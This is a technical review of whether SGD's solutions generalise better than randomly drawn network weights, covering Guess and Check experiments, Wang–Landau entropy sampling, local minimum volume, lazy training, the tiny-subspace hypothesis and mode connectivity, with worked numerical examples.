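The single-pass result limits the noise view, but it is consistent with drift along the zero-loss surface. That drift starts only after a network has fitted its training set, and a network that sees each example once may never reach that stage. The experiments also varied only the batch size, so they don't show whether the learning rate changes the solution in single-pass training.

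## Do randomly drawn solutions generalise as well as SGD's?

Guess and Check has no starting point, no order of learning and no gradient noise. If its solutions predict new data as well as SGD's, then SGD's path isn't needed to explain why overparameterised networks generalise. The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume.

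Mingard and colleagues tested this idea by approximating random draws with an infinitely wide network. Drawing a finite network's weights at random until they fit the training data is more direct but takes a lot of computation. Coin flips would label 32 images of two kinds correctly about once in four billion tries, and each extra image doubles that number. Random networks fit easy tasks more often than coin flips do, but the number of draws needed still grows so fast that the experiments use tiny training sets. Most of these experiments also compare only average accuracy on new data, so equal accuracy would not show that random draws and SGD lead to the same predictions.

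### Sixteen images of zeros and sevens

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) reported that Guess and Check reaches about the same test accuracy as SGD on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Guess and Check redrew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network correctly labelled all its training images, which numbered between 2 and 32 and came from two classes. The network also has solutions that generalise badly. According to *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides of a talk on this work, it can fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

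On larger training sets they tried Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time without using gradients, and again found similar accuracy. But Pattern Search also follows a path, and according to the slides, these larger tests don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

The result depended on how Chiang and colleagues matched the networks. A ReLU network that labels everything correctly can lower its loss by enlarging its weights, without changing any labels. They therefore rescaled each layer to a standard size, recomputed the loss, and compared random and trained networks only when these normalised losses were similar. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this matching, because most random draws have a high loss.

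Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the choice of starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They fitted 2,000 LeNets per method to 16 images of zeros and sevens. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, it averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. When it started from a standard initialisation, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer, it averaged 96.3%. The change of scale did not affect Guess and Check, because it checks only whether the predicted labels are correct.

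A rough calculation shows why large starting weights hurt SGD. Suppose a five-layer network with weights between −0.2 and 0.2 favours the right label by a score z of 0.01. Stretching the weights to the range from −1 to 1 multiplies z by 5⁵, to about 31. The logistic loss multiplies each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^z), so the stretching reduces this factor from about a half to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. SGD therefore almost stops once the labels are right, and has little chance to improve on a random draw.

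Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. The results looked no different from those of ordinary SGD runs. Guess and Check accepts a network even if some training images lie barely on the right side of the decision boundary, whereas SGD goes on to push the boundary away from them.

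Peleg and Hein found that after a single epoch, when SGD's normalised losses were similar to those of random draws, SGD had better average accuracy at the same loss. Networks are matched by loss because SGD's solutions otherwise tend to have lower normalised losses, which could make the comparison unfair. On these tasks, then, the volume that solutions occupy in parameter space does not fully explain how well SGD generalises.

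### Wider and deeper networks

If volume explains generalisation, it should also explain why larger networks often generalise better. Chiang and colleagues reported that random draws improved with width, but Peleg and Hein trace this improvement to how Chiang's team normalised the loss. The normalisation divides a network's output by the Frobenius norm of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A 100-by-100 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10, even though it leaves every input unchanged. Dividing by this norm can therefore shrink the outputs of wide layers far too much, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare.

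Peleg and Hein instead divided the network's output by its greatest sensitivity to small changes in the input, measured on the training and test images. At a fixed loss on this normalised output, wider random networks did worse. Because the conclusion depends so much on the normalisation, they based their main results for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on plain average accuracy.

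By that measure, SGD did better in wider networks in every setting, while random draws did about as well at any width. The proportion of draws that fitted the training data also stayed about the same. Random draws did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did either worse or about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with so few training images.

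In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to fit a partly known matrix. They prove that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width of the factors grows, but better as the number of factors (the depth) grows.

With two random factors, each entry of the product is a sum over hidden units, and each term is a product of two random weights. If the network is wide enough, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so a draw that matches 60 known entries of a 10-by-10 matrix doesn't help predict the other 40. In an experiment by Woodworth and colleagues, gradient descent from small weights recovered the missing entries of such a matrix, so its success came from the path rather than the volume of solutions.

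Depth has the opposite effect because products of many random matrices are nearly rank one. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio between the product's two singular values roughly doubles with each extra factor, so after ten factors it is typically around 1,000. Three entries of a rank-one 2-by-2 matrix determine the fourth (if none is zero), so a draw that matches three entries probably gets the fourth nearly right. This helps only if the true matrix has low rank. The effect also weakens with width. For 100-by-100 matrices, the ratio between the two largest singular values grows by only about 0.5% per factor.

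The matrix result shows that depth is not always a bad architectural bias. It does not refute Peleg and Hein's finding on depth, since the architectures and tasks are very different.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more encouraging result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and we draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from those that fit n examples. The probability that it makes a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most of order

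wdWD/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer, w neurons must reproduce the small network's neurons. Their incoming weights must be close to the right values, which means near zero for weights from irrelevant neurons. This constrains about wW weights per layer, while the other neurons' incoming weights can take any value. The region of suitable weights is therefore a tiny fraction of weight space, but far larger than if all W² weights in each layer had to be right. The result then follows from the earlier argument that turned the prior probability of the true function into a bound on errors. The extra factor of d covers the effect of small weight errors as they pass through the layers.

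For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the expression wdWD is 150,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million weights. Random draws can therefore generalise from far fewer examples than the network has weights. However, the bound grows with W, so random draws could still generalise worse as the network widens. The bound is also much weaker when some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, it is of order Wε, so for a network 1,000 neurons wide it is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang's theorem also does not compare random draws with SGD, which might generalise even better.

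### How to count solutions without finding them by chance

Researchers used Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics, to work with more than a few dozen images. It estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, even when these counts differ by thousands of orders of magnitude.

The method is simplest when the weights are binary. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Their base model has 75,958 weights and so about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm walks through the settings and improves its estimate of g as it goes:

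1. Start from random weights, with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), a count of zero visits to each pair, and a factor f = e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the flips with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g by f for the pair where the walk now stands, and add one to that pair's count.
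5. When every pair's count is at least about 80% of the average, reset the counts to zero and replace f with its square root. Repeat from step 2 until ln f falls to 2⁻¹⁷.

The rule in step 3 makes the walk visit rare pairs more often than a plain random walk would. Suppose one setting in 1,000 fits the data and each proposal is a fresh random setting. A plain random walk would spend 0.1% of its time at the fitting setting. With the correct g, the walk always accepts a move to the fitting setting but accepts a move away from it only once in 999 proposals, so it spends half its time there. If the estimate of g is too low for some pair, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. These corrections get smaller as f shrinks.

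The result is correct only up to a constant factor, which is enough to find the test accuracy at which g is largest among the settings that fit all the training data. Since g falls very steeply on either side of this peak, Guess and Check would almost certainly find a setting with close to that test accuracy.

Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran one walk in each, and occasionally let neighbouring walks swap weights. They also restricted the walks to weights that gave at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-point range around the peak. Even so, the slowest case took almost a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

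### Typical solutions that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, had already applied this kind of sampling to networks with continuous weights. (This is not the Yang who studied noise in a tilted valley.) They treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the system's energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. For larger networks, they replaced the random flips with simulated molecular dynamics, which moves all the weights at once. To keep the volumes finite, they confined each weight to a range that is smaller for wider networks.

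They then asked which test performance has the highest entropy at each training loss, and compared it with the average of 40 to 200 SGD runs at the same loss. In most of their tasks, the typical solution was better than SGD's:

- On a task with 40 points from two spirals, a network with 116 weights did much better at the highest-entropy accuracy than with SGD.
- On 250 MNIST images, the typical solution of a network with 362 weights scored about 76% at a training loss of 0.04, and SGD scored 68%.
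- On 2,500 photographs of deer and frogs, a small ResNet also showed a clear advantage for typical solutions.
- On a chemistry task with a pretrained language model, the two were close.

This goes beyond the volume hypothesis, which requires only that typical solutions generalise well, not that they generalise better than SGD's. It also contradicts Peleg and Hein, who found that SGD's solutions generalised much better than randomly drawn ones.

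The advantage of typical solutions shrank as the networks got wider. On a spiral regression task with 250 points, they generalised clearly better than Adam's solutions with hidden layers of 30 neurons, but not with layers of 1,000. Yang and colleagues used Adam as the baseline in this task because SGD did much worse. They saw the same tendency in the house-price, MNIST and chemistry tasks. Peleg and Hein also found that SGD improves relative to random solutions as width increases. Perhaps gradient methods are poor at searching very narrow networks. Peleg and Hein noticed that even their narrowest LeNet had weights that would generalise well, because SGD found them when it trained on 400 images, but it did not find them with the small training sets.

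### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues propose that the two groups disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein trained on at most 32 images, and Yang and colleagues mostly on hundreds or thousands. To test intermediate sizes, Pakman and colleagues estimated the peak of g for ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The results for the base model, as percentages of test images classified correctly, were:

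| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Gap in points | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

More data narrows the gap, but 13.5 points is still a lot. On MNIST, random solutions with 600 images do worse than gradient descent with 300. Part of the narrowing is unavoidable because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. The ratio of their errors rises on MNIST. With 30 images, random solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they make 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, so the gap there narrows by either measure.

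The gap doesn't always narrow with more images either. For a deeper model on MNIST, it was 8.3 points with 300 images and 12.6 with 600, although gradient descent's results varied by about five points between runs. The gap also depends on how the baseline is trained. The table uses full-batch training. With minibatches, the base model's gap on MNIST at 600 images was only 6.7 points, because minibatch training did worse.

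Binary weights limit how widely the result applies. Each weight must be −1 or 1, so a useless connection can't shrink to zero and no weight can change slightly. The gradient baseline therefore uses BinaryConnect, in which Adam adjusts a real-valued copy of each weight and the network uses only the copy's sign. Pakman and colleagues say they are not modelling modern large-scale training.

### Is it really the amount of data?

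The number of examples alone can't explain why the earlier experiments disagree. Peleg and Hein's experiment with 32 images and Yang and colleagues' with 40 spiral points had opposite results. Forty points cover a plane far better than 600 images cover the space of all images, so one could define "enough data" relative to the task's difficulty. But the spiral network also had only about three weights per example, whereas LeNet had more than 300 with 32 images.

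Sorting the experiments by this ratio gives a fairly clear pattern, with one exception.

| Experiment | Training examples | Weights | Weights per example | Which generalises better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 250 | 362 | 1.4 | Typical solution |
| Yang and colleagues, two spirals | 40 | 116 | 3 | Typical solution |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 730 | 6,661 | 9 | Typical solution |
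| Yang and colleagues, deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | 17 | Typical solution |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices, wider network | 730 | 33,200 | 45 | Almost equal |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST | 600 | 75,958 | 127 | Gradient descent |
| Peleg and Hein, MNIST | 16 | Over 10,000 | Over 600 | SGD |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST | 30 | 75,958 | 2,532 | Gradient descent |
| Yang and colleagues, spiral regression | 250 | 1,005,001 | 4,020 | About equal |

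The networks in which typical solutions generalise better than those found by the gradient method are barely overparameterised. The MNIST network has 362 weights, but fixing its exact outputs for 250 images in ten classes would mean satisfying 2,500 equations. Fitting only the labels is easier, but the puzzle about generalisation usually concerns networks that are far more overparameterised. The last row doesn't fit the pattern, since the gradient method should have a strong advantage in a network with 4,020 weights per example.

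Pakman and colleagues' results contain a partial test, which they don't discuss, of whether the gap depends only on the number of weights per example. Their wider model has almost exactly twice as many weights as the base model, so the base model with 300 images and the wider model with 600 both have 253 weights per example. Between these two cases, with full-batch training, the gap fell from 16.6 to 11.9 points on MNIST and from 14.4 to 11.5 on Fashion-MNIST. Doubling the number of weights while keeping the data fixed changed the gap by at most 2.4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

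That supports their explanation, but the minibatch results are less clear. At 253 weights per example, doubling the data reduced the gap from 11.7 to 10.2 points on MNIST but raised it from 7.3 to 11.7 on Fashion-MNIST. Doubling the weights with the data fixed widened the gap in five of six cases. Given how much the runs varied, a factor of two is probably too small a change to distinguish between the two explanations.

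The experiments also use different definitions of a fit. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accept any setting of the weights that labels all the training examples correctly. Yang and colleagues confine the weights to a fixed range and compare solutions at the same training loss, down to very low losses. On MNIST, the typical test accuracy rose as the training loss fell from about 0.37 to 0.02, then levelled off. A network with bounded weights can reach such a low loss only if it classifies the training images correctly by a comfortable margin. Some of SGD's apparent advantage over random draws could therefore come from comparing its low-loss solutions with draws that only have to label the training examples correctly. The difference in loss can't explain all of the advantage, given Peleg and Hein's comparison after one epoch.

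### The volume around one trained network

Other studies start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before it stops working. This is feasible for much larger models, but it tests a different claim. Pakman and colleagues' hypothesis is about the total volume of all solutions that generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses the same name for the claim that gradient descent tends to find individual minima with a large volume. That claim could be true even if those minima generalise badly.

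Both measurements of local volume work in roughly the same way, by moving from the trained weights in random directions and recording the distance r at which the network performs too badly or behaves too differently. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. This average is hard to estimate from a sample when n is large. With a million weights, a direction in which the edge is just 1% further away contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much, so a few directions that the sample misses may contain nearly all the volume.

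Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for it afterwards. Their main definition of the neighbourhood is the set of weight settings that give output probabilities close to the trained network's, and they measure its size under the distribution of starting weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this neighbourhood. That is nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, which seems high. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true probability may be much higher.

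They find that overfitted networks, which generalise badly, have smaller neighbourhoods, and that a language model's neighbourhood shrinks during training, as one would expect if it is learning a more complex function. They doubt the strong version of the volume hypothesis, that training amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer a weaker version, that training chooses between regions roughly in proportion to their volume but doesn't sample faithfully inside each region.

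Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the volume of the minimum around each one, using only the loss on a small subset of the data. Networks trained on more data also fit this subset and generalised much better than networks trained on the subset alone, but their minima were much smaller. With little data, gradient descent therefore found large minima that generalised badly rather than the small ones that generalised well.

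This supports their version of the hypothesis and counts against the idea that the flattest solutions are the best. It also suggests why more data helps. Additional examples shrink almost all minima, but the bad ones shrink faster, so the good ones become relatively large. Networks that had also trained on mislabelled images likewise had smaller volumes, with minor exceptions on CIFAR-10 when there were few such images.

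Fan and colleagues' result is compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD beats random draws on small datasets, because a solution found by SGD could be better than a typical random draw and still much worse than one found with more data. But their comparison can't show how SGD's solutions rank among random ones, because all the networks in it came from gradient-based training. They also found exceptions in modular arithmetic and in an artificial task called the Swiss roll, where the minima that training found were smaller than those from larger datasets. They suggest that many small minima of a similar kind might together have the largest volume.

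### Delayed generalisation as slow relaxation

The difference between one large minimum and many small ones matters for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data well only much later, with no change in the training data. Researchers often study grokking in networks that learn modular arithmetic, which is calculation with remainders, for example after division by 97.

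*Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?*, a follow-up to Yang and colleagues' work that Pakman and colleagues cite, compares a network that memorises quickly to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes a glass. The glass is stuck in a disordered state and can take a very long time to settle into a more stable one. On this account, the network has reached a low loss but not the part of the low-loss region with the most volume. It generalises later, as its weights slowly drift towards the higher-entropy state.

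Yang and colleagues saw something like this drift in their 362-weight MNIST network. They simulated the weights as atoms at a low constant temperature, with random jolts. Test accuracy rose slowly towards the 76% that the entropy calculation predicts. The training loss was also falling, so they looked only at moments when it lay between 0.040 and 0.041. Accuracy still rose over time, so a better fit to the training data can't be the whole explanation. The result is an average of four simulations of a tiny network that did not show grokking, and the jolts were not minibatch noise.

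If the account is right, a network's predictions depend on the path SGD took if training stops early, but this dependence disappears if training continues long enough, and the predictions become typical of solutions in the loss landscape. How much the path matters in practice would then depend on how long this relaxation takes.

Fan and colleagues report that in modular arithmetic, the volume around the network shrinks steadily during grokking, as the network moves from a flat minimum to a sharp one. This seems to conflict with the idea that training relaxes towards higher entropy. However, local volume can shrink while entropy rises, because entropy depends on all the weight settings with a given loss and accuracy, while local volume covers only those around one network. If there are 10³⁰ generalising minima, each with 10⁻²⁰ times the volume of a single memorising one, together they still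 have 10¹⁰ times its volume. Measuring both quantities in the same run would show whether this happens.

### An experiment that would decide it

No existing experiment separately varies dataset size, weights per example and what counts as a fit. One could do this with a single task and one family of networks with continuous weights. Training sets of 40, 400 and 4,000 examples, each with networks of 3, 30 and 300 weights per example, would give nine combinations of dataset size and weights per example. The largest network would have 1.2 million weights, only slightly more than the largest that Yang and colleagues sampled.

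For each combination, Wang–Landau sampling would estimate the typical test accuracy under the usual distribution of starting weights. SGD would start from the same distribution, with a carefully tuned learning rate. The experimenters would compare the two twice, once among all weight settings with no training errors and once at equal training loss with the same limits on the weights.

If Pakman and colleagues are right, SGD's lead should shrink as the dataset grows, even when the number of weights per example stays the same. If the lead depends on that ratio instead, it should stay constant when the ratio does, and grow with the size of the network when the dataset is fixed. If the lead appears only among weight settings with no training errors and disappears at equal loss, the earlier studies mostly disagreed about what counts as fitting the data. If SGD's solutions still generalise better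 with 4,000 examples at equal loss, whatever the ratio, volume is not enough to explain how well they generalise on that task.

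## How much of parameter space SGD explores

SGD explores very little of weight space on its way to a solution. How little can be judged by the number of directions a run moves in, the distance it covers, the kind of directions it uses or the number of basins it visits. The answers differ across these criteria, as do their implications for path dependence. A short distance, for example, seems to favour the view that the solution depends on the run's history, since a run that can't go far must end near where it started.

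### Counting directions

Every step of plain SGD adds a multiple of one gradient to the weights. With a constant learning rate, the total movement after T steps is

w(T) − w(0) = −η [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T − 1)].

After T steps, SGD has changed the weights by a combination of T gradient vectors, so a run can move in at most T independent directions. A million steps in a network with a billion weights therefore explore at most 0.1% of the independent directions. Momentum doesn't raise this limit, because it only adds up earlier gradients. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, but each step still adds at most one new direction.

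The limit doesn't rule out any solution, since the straight line from the starting point to any solution is a single direction. It also doesn't make the final solution depend on the starting point. For example, if the loss is half the squared distance from its lowest point, gradient descent moves straight towards that point from anywhere. Every run then uses only one direction, however many weights there are, and all runs end at the same point.

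### Lazy training

In a very wide network, each weight may hardly move at all during training. This is the lazy regime, and a network built from m copies of the earlier two-weight neuron shows how it arises:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ) x / √m.

Each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output at a typical size of about 1, whatever the width. Suppose the output for x = 1 has to change by 1. The gradient of the output is bⱼ/√m with respect to aⱼ and aⱼ/√m with respect to bⱼ, so the squared length of the whole gradient is 2m × 1/m = 2. Moving the weights by s times this gradient changes the output by about 2s, so s = 1/2 is enough, and each weight moves by 1/(2√m).

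| Neurons m | Movement of each weight | Total distance moved | Distance as a share of the starting weights' length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.71 | 0.05% |

As the network gets wider, each weight moves less during training, because more weights contribute to the same change in output. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights therefore hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model around its initial weights.

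In this model the total distance doesn't depend on the width. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) describes proving a similar result for realistic networks as an open problem. It also raises the question of whether, for a given random start, the solutions for most training sets lie in a small subspace close to that start. If so, a network's effective capacity could be much smaller than its number of weights suggests.

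Width alone doesn't make training lazy. If we divide the sum over the m hidden units by m instead of √m, each weight has to move by about 0.5 to change the output by 1, at any width. Theorists call this the mean-field regime. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020) work in this regime in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* and stress that the weights move away from their starting values.

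Practical networks usually seem to leave the lazy regime. The standard initialisation in Woodworth and colleagues' MNIST experiment was just outside it, and Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 moved a long way from its random start. Progressive sharpening, the rise in curvature during training, is another sign, because a lazy network behaves like a linear model, and a linear model with squared-error loss has the same curvature everywhere. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpening is weaker in wide networks, which also fits the calculation above.

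### Distance grows slowly with time

Outside the lazy regime, the weights keep moving away from their initial values, but more and more slowly. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) tracked this distance before the learning rate first drops, mostly using a 44-layer ResNet. The distance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps at every batch size they tried.

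For comparison, a random walk on flat ground moves away from its starting point by a distance proportional to √t. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies that distance by about 32, but only doubles a distance proportional to log t.

Hoffer and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing SGD to a random walk on a random, hilly landscape. To travel a distance d, the walker has to cross barriers whose height grows with d, and the time needed to cross a barrier is exponential in its height. If the height is proportional to d, the time t needed to travel that distance is about e^d, so d is about log t.

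Hoffer and colleagues used this picture to explain why large batches had generalised worse than small ones. Researchers usually compare batch sizes over the same number of epochs, so large-batch runs take fewer steps and travel less far. When they gave large batches as many steps as small ones, and adjusted the learning rate and the normalisation layers, the gap in accuracy disappeared. They also found that training for longer at the high initial learning rate improved the final accuracy, even while the validation error was not changing.

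Logarithmic growth alone is weak evidence for barriers, because it can occur without them. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights of a linear classifier on separable data also grow like log t, even though its convex loss has no barriers. The two cases aren't identical, because Hoffer and colleagues measured the early phase of training, when the network may not yet separate the data.

How far a run travels through parameter space also doesn't determine which solution it reaches. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) reports that extra steps fail to close the generalisation gap for very large batches and for full-batch training. Runs that had travelled equally far still reached very different minima. Travelling far may be necessary to reach a wide minimum, but it isn't sufficient.

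The direction of the weights settles sooner than their position. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) saved a ResNet50 after each of 90 epochs on ImageNet and treated each checkpoint's weights as a vector from the origin. The average cosine similarity between pairs of checkpoints was 0.76, where 1 means the same direction and two random vectors in 25.6 million dimensions would score about 0. Without momentum and weight decay, the average rose to 0.98, so the weights barely changed direction, and accuracy was about eight points lower.

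Singh and colleagues found that the angle between the weights and their starting direction stopped growing at around epoch 30, a third of the way through training. After that, the weights mostly moved back and forth in small steps, and more than 99% of them could be frozen with little effect on the rest of training. This suggests that much of the solution is in place by then, although it doesn't show that a different first third would have led to a different solution.

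### The tiny subspace

The strongest claim of locality is that training happens in about as many directions as there are classes in the data. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, started from the observation that the Hessian of a network that sorts inputs into k classes has about k large eigenvalues and a great many small ones. They split the gradient into a part within the top k Hessian directions and a part outside them, and measured

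f_top = (squared length of the part inside) / (squared length of the whole gradient).

The fraction of the gradient that lies in the top few directions starts small but soon rises close to 1. In a network with about 90,000 weights trained to classify MNIST digits, the top ten directions contained nearly the whole gradient. The same was true of convolutional networks and a ResNet18. After about the first hundred steps, the top ten directions changed slowly, while the next ten changed quickly.

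To first order, one gradient step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of this length lies in the top directions, a step within them should lower the loss almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that gradient descent may happen mostly in this tiny subspace. In a simplified model of two tight clusters of data, it happens entirely in such a subspace, because the data span only two directions and the loss is flat in all the others.

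Later experimenters tested the suggestion directly by training a network with ordinary SGD until the gradient lay in the top directions, then projecting every further step either onto those directions or onto all the others. The loss stopped falling when steps were confined to the top directions, but fell as quickly as before when they were confined to the rest, often called the bulk. Zakarin and Singh (2025) summarise this work in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, writing that the concentration of the gradient is a by-product of minibatch noise and not the cause of learning.

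A valley with one steep and one gentle direction shows how this can happen. Let the loss be

L = (100x² + y²)/2,

and suppose the weights are at y = 1, with noise keeping x about 0.05 away from the valley floor. The gradient is then (5, 1), so 96% of its squared length is in the steep direction. But the steep direction accounts for only 0.125 of the loss, and each new minibatch pushes x away from the floor again. Moving along y would remove the other 0.5. With full batches and small steps, x settles at zero, and the gradient then points entirely along the valley.

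We can also calculate when a noisy step helps. Along a direction with curvature h, at distance z from the bottom and with gradient noise of variance v, a step lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2hz² / (h²z² + v).

Without noise, the step-size limit is 2/h. Setting η = 0.01 and v = 25 in both directions of the valley produces the jitter of 0.05 in x. The limit is then 0.01 in the steep direction and 0.077 in the gentle one. Since η equals the steep limit, steps make no progress in that direction on average. A step size between the two limits raises the expected loss in the steep direction and lowers it in the gentle one.

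*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a range of step sizes exists for quadratic losses in many dimensions if the steep directions are steep enough compared with the rest. It also proves that when SGD uses a constant step size and starts far from the minimum, the gradient first turns away from the steep directions and later settles almost entirely within them. These proofs don't cover real networks, where the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters change.

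### What the follow-ups found

Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, replicated the failure of the top directions in a form of training where four workers each take five steps on their own data and then average their weights. In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, training stalled when confined to the top directions and continued almost normally without them.

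Zakarin and Singh found a brief exception at the start of training. When they switched to the top directions after only 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50, so some useful learning happens in those directions very early on.

They also left out the top directions from the start of training. At small learning rates this worked about as well as ordinary SGD, but at larger ones the curvature kept rising and training often diverged. A fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 40.8% test accuracy with ordinary SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. Without the top 20 directions it reached between 20% and 33%, depending on how many images they used to estimate the Hessian. *BSFA* (2025) similarly found that scaling the steps in the top directions up or down hardly changed how quickly the loss fell, though smaller steps there made training smoother.

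The top directions affect the result, even though they contribute little to lowering the loss. Zakarin and Singh got their best test accuracies when they gave the top directions relatively more weight, and their lowest training losses when they favoured the bulk. This fits the noise view, in which oscillations in the steep directions push the weights towards flatter regions.

Training can still work within some small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions in weight space by how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change to the starting weights. Training worked almost normally when restricted to about 750 "chaotic" directions, which magnify the change, or to about 1,000 "stable" directions, which shrink it. It failed in the "bulk", where the change passes through almost unaltered, unless the subspace included about 4,000 directions.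 The Hessian experiments use "bulk" for a different set of directions, so the results don't conflict. The Jacobian results show that training can succeed when restricted to a small subspace, but not that unrestricted training stays there.

The original claim is right that SGD's gradient lies mainly in a few steep directions at most moments, but the progress that takes a network to its solution happens largely in other directions.

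Dimlioglu and colleagues show that workers who start from the same weights soon disagree most along the steep directions, where the noise is strongest. Their formula implies that this disagreement stops growing, because the curvature keeps pulling the weights back. In a nearly flat direction, the variance between workers keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise in a steep direction has 100 times the variance of the noise in a flat one, and the learning rate times the curvature (ηh) is 1 in the steep direction, the variance between workers in the flat direction catches up after 100 steps. There are also far more flat directions than steep ones. On this quadratic approximation, lasting differences between runs should build up mainly in the flat directions.

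### Curved paths between solutions

In some networks, solutions that look separate along a straight line are joined by a curve with no rise in loss. The earlier network with two hidden neurons, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, had a loss barrier between the perfect fit that used only neuron 1 and the one that used only neuron 2. Now set

a₁ = b₁ = cos θ  and  a₂ = b₂ = sin θ,

and let θ go from 0 to 90 degrees. The output for x = 1 is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 all the way, so the loss never leaves zero.

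Shevchenko and Mondelli prove that something close to this holds for wide networks trained by SGD using each example only once. Removing half the neurons of a wide trained network and doubling the contribution of the rest barely raises its loss. One can therefore gradually switch off half of the first network, change the idle neurons into neurons from the second network, and then shift the output over to them. For two-layer networks, this gives a path of seven straight segments. If the step size is small enough, the rise in loss along the path shrinks roughly like √(log N / N), where N is the number of neurons. Ignoring constants, that is 0.21 for 100 neurons and 0.03 for 10,000. The two runs can differ in starting point, samples and length. However, the constants in the proof grow exponentially with training time, and the version for deeper networks keeps the first and last layers fixed.

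The evidence for practical networks is experimental. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues joined two trained networks with a smooth curve, then bent the curve until the loss was low all along it. Draxler and colleagues used AutoNEB, which places a chain of networks between the two solutions, links neighbours with imaginary springs, and moves the networks at right angles to the chain to lower their loss. It inserts another network wherever the loss between neighbours is still high.

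Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, question how well these methods work. They report that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script limited the results to solutions that were already close together. When they ran AutoNEB four times on ResNets, it did not find low-loss paths. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one.

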